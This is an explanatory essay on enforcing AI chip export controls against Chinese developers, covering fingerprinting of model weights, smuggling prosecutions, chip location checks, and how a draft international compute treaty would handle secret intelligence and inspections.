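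Even a photograph of Moonshot's servers in Thailand might not have proved a breach. In June, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried a gap in the rules allowed Chinese companies to acquire the chips through subsidiaries abroad. New guidance was meant to close the gap. Whether a server in Thailand was illegal could therefore depend on who owned it and when they bought it, which a satellite image cannot show.

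### Evidence inside the models

Will DePue tested part of both charges without secret sources. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented DePue's analysis of models that Chinese companies had published. Anyone can download these models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Before training a model, a developer fills it with random numbers, which a computer generates with a formula from a starting number called a seed. On an Nvidia chip, many processor cores share this work, so the number of cores affects where each value goes. Training changes the values but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that would reproduce them.

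Six models from four companies, including DeepSeek's V4 models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, matched chips with 148 or 152 cores, which are the Blackwell designs. DePue measured each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds random variation. In a search that large, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest match for each of the six models measured between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

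The official who accused DeepSeek in February was therefore probably right about the chips. DeepSeek did not release the V4 models until April, so the official must have relied on something other than the published weights. The match shows where the random numbers came from, and DePue infers that the same chips did the training. It does not show where the chips were, how the company got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law. DePue also could not distinguish a GB300 from a GB200, so the analysis supports Kratsios's charge only in broad terms.

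Satellite pictures would do little to establish where the chips are. DePue estimates that training Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 chips. Nvidia fits 72 GB200s into a rack that draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 2,500 chips would fill about 35 racks and draw about 4 megawatts, equivalent to one hall in an ordinary data centre. A satellite could confirm that a building exists in Inner Mongolia but could not show which chips were inside.

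Now that developers know about DePue's method, they could evade it by generating the starting numbers for their next model on a different kind of processor, which would leave no Blackwell trace. They cannot recall the copies of the six models that people have already downloaded, so that evidence will survive even if the method stops working on new models.

The same analysis can count in a company's favour. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese developers matched Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation. But Hopper includes both the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and the H100, which it never could, and the two leave the same fingerprint. Gregory Allen testified to Congress that DeepSeek would be confessing to activity illegal under American law if it said it had trained on H100s. DeepSeek says it used H800s, but a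 company with H100s would have reason to say the same, so the statement is hard to verify.

### What prosecutors show

Smuggling cases produce much more public evidence than the accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot, because prosecutors have to prove them in court. In 2025 the Justice Department charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals in Florida with conspiring to export Nvidia chips without licences. The news report *Alleged AI chip smuggling to China leads to U.S. calls* describes fake contracts, false shipping documents, a front company in Tampa and nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. Prosecutors alleged that 400 older A100 chips had reached China through Malaysia. Officers stopped 10 supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s being shipped through Thailand.

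A jury could convict on the contracts and bank transfers without hearing how agents came to suspect the Tampa company. Unlike an official accusing DeepSeek, prosecutors therefore have a second body of evidence that they can show in place of the original tip. Other smugglers still learn something from that evidence, for example that money wired from China to a small American buyer attracts attention.

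Trackers can serve as evidence too. A Reuters source said that agents sometimes install them with only administrative approval and sometimes with a judge's warrant, and that a warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal case. Defence lawyers can question how the device worked and where agents put it, but this is much less damaging than what prosecutors risked in the 1978 Kampiles trial, because a smuggling prosecutor has to show only that the chips left without a licence.

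The affidavit in the Yang case shows how investigators sanitise such evidence. By quoting the message about trackers, it revealed to the defendants that agents had obtained their texts, but it left out the sender's name. The defendants probably knew who had sent the message, but other smugglers who dealt with the same person might not.

Prosecutions may understate what the government knows, since it can decline to bring cases that it could prove only by exposing a source. The cases it does bring can still be very large. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), citing an NBC report.

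Administrative penalties require less public proof. Commerce Department investigators began examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, in 2024 on suspicion that it was routing Nvidia chips to China, and the government blacklisted it in late November 2026. But Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings by 1 December, and noted that most of the published account came from unnamed officials. A blacklisting can cut a company off from its suppliers without giving outsiders enough evidence to judge whether the penalty was justified.

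### Chips that report their own location

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some of this investigation unnecessary. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion, or to use such a mechanism in some other way. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of the buyer's site, statements by companies, and location signals from the chips themselves.

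*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Owners who know the date of an audit could move smuggled chips in or out of the building beforehand.

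Location signals are harder to prepare for. A server at a known place sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be on the Chinese mainland. Publishing this method does little to weaken it, because smugglers cannot speed up the signal. They can still unplug the chip, or try to extract its secret key and answer from a computer in Singapore. A chip's failure to answer would not prove smuggling, since some customers keep their machines offline for security.

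The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, but never put this in writing. Three companies that develop location technology have written to Congress to support the bill, which would profit them.

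Congress had not enacted the bill by early December. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, together with two other export measures, and that Beijing denounced the plan in July. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that the text of the defence bill would appear within days.

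### Who owns the information

A smuggler who finds a tracker can throw it away, and agents then have to start again with another shipment. A government keeps its spy satellites even after its targets learn to hide from them, as India's engineers did before the country's 1998 nuclear tests.

Much of the other information belongs to companies. Nvidia knows which manufacturer bought a chip, and the manufacturer knows where it sent the server. A cloud provider knows who rents the computing power. At the December hearing, a senator asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia hardware. He answered that the renters were not his customers and that it was hard to know the end users. A government therefore has to piece together a chip's history from several firms, any of which may stop helping if publication hurts its business.

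This may explain how the server makers responded to the Reuters report. Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. A company with foreign customers would have reason to answer this way whether or not it was helping the government. Reuters' source said agents sometimes obtain a company's consent and sometimes install trackers without its knowledge.

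Nvidia has developed a location system called Fleet Intelligence, but Huang told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. More would probably refuse if Washington used the system's data to publicly accuse one of them. A legal requirement would make refusal harder, but buyers could still choose other chips. Beijing already obstructs imports of Nvidia chips and promotes Chinese suppliers, which are well behind in capability but have no reason to tell Washington where their chips are.

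## How could an agreement on AI computing power handle secret evidence?

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits computing power for AI, so Washington based its charges against DeepSeek and Moonshot on American export rules. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China had not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

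Researchers have worked out how states could check one another's compliance with limits on computing power. The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt the articles does not exist.

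### The draft treaty's rules on intelligence

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Owners would have to keep any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Each government would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of the chips in these groups, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register every 90 days. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only members at first, would govern the agreement and could act only if all members agreed. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

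Article X borrows the ABM Treaty's promises not to interfere with other parties' national technical means or hide from them. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft defines national technical means, and its definition covers satellite, aerial, signals and cyber capabilities. These broad categories reveal little about any particular system, but including cyber raises a problem that Scher and colleagues do not address. A company that fixes a security flaw in its data centre could be interfering with a foreign agency that was using the flaw. The promise protects only monitoring that complies with international law, and governments would probably disagree about whether hacking does.

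No article clearly obliges a party to hand over intelligence about another party's hidden chips. A party that chose to share it would give it to a division of the technical body, which would have to protect state and commercial secrets. Scher and colleagues write that this division must convince intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. They cite as precedents the IAEA's confidentiality rules and intelligence agencies' custom of not passing on shared information without the supplier's permission.

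The last paragraph of Article X would undo much of this protection by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If Japan told the technical body about hidden chips in China, China would get the report. An intelligence agency would therefore submit only what it was willing to show the accused country. Scher and colleagues want both powers to have all the information because they expect each to trust only its own analysis.

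The same paragraph is hard to reconcile with the rules on whistleblowers, people inside a project who report a breach. Parties would have to protect them and their families from retaliation, offer them asylum and arrange their safe passage. The technical body could disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and unauthorised disclosure would itself violate the agreement. But the body would also have to send the whistleblower's report to both powers, and a report can identify its author without naming them. Scher and colleagues do not say which rule prevails.

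A party with "credible information" could request a challenge inspection, but the draft does not define "credible information" or specify how much of it the party must reveal. The Council could ask for more information before deciding. If it approved the request, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until they entered, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the team's members. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

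In an appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier for governments to share. They suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of chip sales records instead of reading all of them, and that police share what they learn from undercover purchases. They estimate that satellites and electricity data work well for finding clusters of 10,000 H100s or more but are of little or no use for clusters of 1,000. Whistleblowers could help at any size.

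### What the two surveys leave out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three that rely on people are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so a violator who defeats one still has to defeat the others. The technical layers need much more research, while the other three could start soon.

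National intelligence, the sixth layer, can work without the other side's cooperation, but Baker and colleagues consider it more adversarial, of unclear effectiveness and harder for third parties to verify. They expect that a country without strong intelligence services could trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States, because each would have an interest in doing so. Baker and colleagues would not let an international agency do its own spying. They write only that it "may help" if national agencies share what they know with an international verifier. Their account of this layer doesn't explain how to edit a report, limit who sees it or decide how much the accused may learn.

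The whistleblower programme proposed by Baker and colleagues comes closer to protecting a source. Companies would regularly send relevant employees to an office secured by the verifying side, and every visit would last equally long, so security officers could not tell which visitor had reported something. The programme works best when many people know about the breach. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 529 people knew, the number of contributors named in the paper on Meta's Llama 3, a report would be almost certain. If ten people knew, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that AI could reduce the number of people such projects need.

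Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list human informants, cyber operations and analysis of power grids as ways to find undeclared data centres. They do not explain how a state would share the results or persuade anyone else of them, and they leave enforcement outside their scope. Their main advice is not to depend on finding secret data centres, because they think a state could probably hide 5,000-chip clusters, each drawing about 6 megawatts, and link them to train one model. They would instead track chips from the plants that make them, of which there are fewer than 20.

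### A warehouse with 20,000 chips

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and an informant tells the CIA that a warehouse in China holds 20,000 undeclared chips, each as powerful as an H100. The case would work the same with the countries reversed. Ten people know what is in the building. At the prices Scher and colleagues give for 2025, the chips are worth about $625 million. They are still in their boxes, so they draw no power and give off no heat for a satellite to detect.

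The warehouse holds 1,250 times as many chips as anyone may keep undeclared. The draft treats chips stored in the same place as a cluster, so Washington would only have to show that they were in the warehouse and not on the register, without proving that anyone had used them.

At eight chips per server, the owner has 2,500 servers to move. If a lorry carries 100 servers, that is 25 loads, which a crew could take away in one night.

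| What Washington does | Who learns what | Time to move the chips | If the tip is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses China publicly and names the building | Everyone learns the charge and the place | No limit, and no inspectors on the way | Washington loses credibility, and the public cannot tell an error from a successful removal |
| Protests privately | Beijing, the Director-General and the Council learn of the concern | Five days before Beijing has to explain | Beijing can clear up the mistake quietly |
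| Gives the technical body a confidential tip | Both powers under the draft, or a few officials if the body could keep the tip to itself | Five days or more under the draft, or until inspectors ask to visit | The body drops the matter and trusts Washington less next time |
| Requests a challenge inspection | Beijing learns the place when the Council takes up the request | As long as the Council debates, then up to 24 hours under watch | Inspectors report that they found nothing |

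A public accusation protects the evidence and the informant least. China could move the chips out before journalists asked to see the warehouse, and its security officers would have only ten people to question. If Washington withheld the address and said only that China had hidden 20,000 chips, the informant would be better protected, but nobody outside the two governments could check the charge, and Beijing would still know that someone had talked.

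A private protest works best if there is an innocent explanation. Under Article XI, Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. It might show that the boxes hold ordinary office computers, much as the Soviets persuaded American officials in the 1970s that some suspicious silos were control posts. If the boxes do hold AI chips, Beijing could blame a careless company and add the chips to its next register. Washington would get what it most wants, chips under inspection, without a public quarrel. But American analysts had years to watch the Soviet silos, which could not be moved overnight, whereas a government acting in bad faith could use the five days to empty the warehouse.

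A confidential tip is more useful if the technical body can keep it secret. Its staff could compare manufacturers' sales records with the Chinese register to find servers that were sold but not declared. If they found 2,500 such servers, they could ask the buyer about them without mentioning an informant, because the records alone would justify the question. The search would not put the informant at risk, and it would weed out many false tips before anyone in China heard of them. Under the draft, however, the technical body would have to send Beijing a copy of the tip. Washington would therefore do better to keep the tip to itself and ask in general terms for an audit of sales records.

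A challenge inspection can produce evidence that anyone may see. Inspectors would count the boxes, photograph them and write down the serial numbers. Nvidia's records would show what the chips were, and the register would show that China had not declared them. Washington would not have to reveal how it knew about them. Under Article X, though, the inspectors report to the Council, and the article does not provide for publishing their findings. A government that wanted to convince other countries would have to negotiate in advance for the right to publish them.

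A request to inspect the warehouse would hint at an informant, so Washington could ask to inspect several others at the same time, although each inspection would count towards the limit of 20 a year. Random inspections would give better cover, because an inspector's arrival would no longer suggest that anyone had talked.

The inspectors may also find an empty building. Unlike uranium, computer chips leave no dust behind, so a warehouse emptied the night before looks the same as one that never held a chip. Suppose Washington was 80 per cent sure of the tip, and that the owner of a real hoard had an even chance of removing it in time. Finding nothing would lower Washington's confidence only to

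(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 67 per cent.

A sceptical government that had put the chance at 20 per cent would lower it to 11 per cent, so the inspection would hardly narrow the disagreement. If guards had sealed the site early enough to cut the chance of removal to 5 per cent, Washington's confidence would drop to 17 per cent. An inspection can therefore clear an innocent country only if someone first stops lorries from leaving the site. Under the draft, officials could begin searching vehicles once the Council had called the inspection, but Beijing sits on the Council and would know of the request before then.

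Washington can reduce this problem by having satellites watch the warehouse before making any request. Pictures of 25 lorries leaving on the night after a request would be suggestive and would reveal little about the satellite. They might also show where the lorries went.

### Can inspectors keep up with the chips?

Moving the chips is much easier than using them. To run 20,000 chips, their owner needs a building with about 24 megawatts of power, by Scher and Thiergart's figures, as well as cooling and networking. Setting up such a site takes far longer than a night, and the site is more visible than a warehouse. Inspectors who miss the boxed chips may get another chance to find them when somebody installs them.

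The treaty's deadlines look slow compared with how quickly a large cluster could exceed the limit on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on their assumptions, 20,000 H100s would pass it in about 14 hours. In the five days an accused government has to explain itself, those chips could perform more than eight times the permitted number of operations. The five-day period is already half as long as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Scher and colleagues suggest it may have to be shorter still.

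The proposal would also require a party to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, even within its own borders, and to get the technical body's approval. A lorry full of unannounced chips would then be a breach wherever inspectors found it. The proposal also calls for each country to gather its chips into a limited number of monitored facilities, which would leave fewer legitimate reasons for chips to be elsewhere.

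Tracking chips from the factory would help even more, because comparing production with the register would reveal missing chips without putting an informant at risk. But it would not cover chips made before tracking began. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The hypothetical warehouse would hold between 2 and 20 per cent of that stock. Intelligence would remain one of the few ways to find these older chips, so the need for secret sources would be greatest in the treaty's early years.

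Location checks built into chips would not find the warehouse either, since a chip in a box can't respond to signals. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions were at least two years away. They proposed retrofitting existing chips with tamper-proof enclosures, but that would require finding the chips first.

### What inspectors would see

Companies have reason to fear inspections, because a running data centre holds model weights, training data and customers' information, and foreign inspectors might work for a government that wants them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They would let inspectors report only what is relevant to the agreement, and would allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as military ones. The accused country would also help choose the inspectors, so it could keep out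 people it suspected of spying.

The risk of exposing secrets depends on what inspectors need to learn. To check whether chips are in a warehouse, they need to see boxes and serial numbers, which reveal little more than who bought what. Finding out whether a declared cluster has secretly trained a forbidden model requires knowing what the chips have been computing. For this, Baker and colleagues propose automated tests that would ideally report only whether the operator has complied. Several of these tests depend on hardware that engineers have not yet built or proved secure.

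Baker and colleagues also plan for inconclusive results. The verifying side could first ask for clarification, then concentrate its checks on the suspect facility and demand more detailed output from the tests. If doubts remained, its staff might read the company's code, which Baker and colleagues admit would breach confidentiality. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. These steps suit secret intelligence because an accuser could begin with a question that reveals almost nothing and press harder only if the answer was unsatisfactory. They work less well if the accused can use the time to move the evidence.

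Scher and Thiergart propose building AI data centres away from other computers and from sensitive military installations, so that an agreement would expose fewer secrets. More than 80 per cent of the power data centres use goes to work unrelated to AI, so a rule covering every large data centre would expose many secrets for no benefit.

### When the main parties are also the main spies

The United States and China would supply much of the intelligence, receive all of the technical body's information, and decide together whether to act on it. Each could also veto an inspection of its own territory, as Beijing could in the warehouse example. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors often do in practice. That would be difficult under the draft treaty, because a country that votes against an inspection is using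 a right the treaty gives it. Refusing access would breach the treaty only if the country had first agreed to the inspection.

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless a council blocks them. They reverse that rule, so that inspections need approval, but do not explain why. They may have thought that neither power would sign without a veto. A compromise would be to count an accused member's vote against an inspection only if another member also voted against it, although with only two members, either could then inspect the other at will, up to the annual limit.

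The veto matters more because the draft also allows the use of force. Article XII permits a party with "credible evidence" of forbidden development to take "Protective Actions", meant as a last resort, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to issue a public statement identifying its targets, but it would not have to publish its evidence. The Council would review the action, but because it decides by consensus, an attacking power could block a finding against itself. Washington would therefore need Beijing's consent to inspect the warehouse, but could bomb it without that consent.

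Scher and colleagues reply that states may act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, that spelling out the conditions makes abuse less likely, and that fear of such action would discourage cheating. These points have some force, but a country that knows its rival may attack on undisclosed evidence has a strong reason to demand that evidence, which the rival has an equally strong reason to withhold. Making inspections easier to obtain would reduce the risk of this confrontation, because either side could check a suspicion before acting on it.

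At first, other countries could report what they knew and ask for inspections, but the two powers would decide. Baker and colleagues argue that each power would watch the other, which depends on both wanting violations exposed. Each would often want its rival's violations exposed, but that is less certain when the violator is an ally, as South Korea was in 1975, or when the two governments have just reached a trade deal that neither wants to disturb.

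A third-party inspectorate could be more even-handed, but Baker and colleagues warn that it might take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. They mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Scher and colleagues would let the Council expand and invite other parties to its discussions, with access to the sensitive information they need. A larger Council would include more governments able to judge a charge independently, but also more that could leak a secret, and the consensus rule would give each new member a veto.
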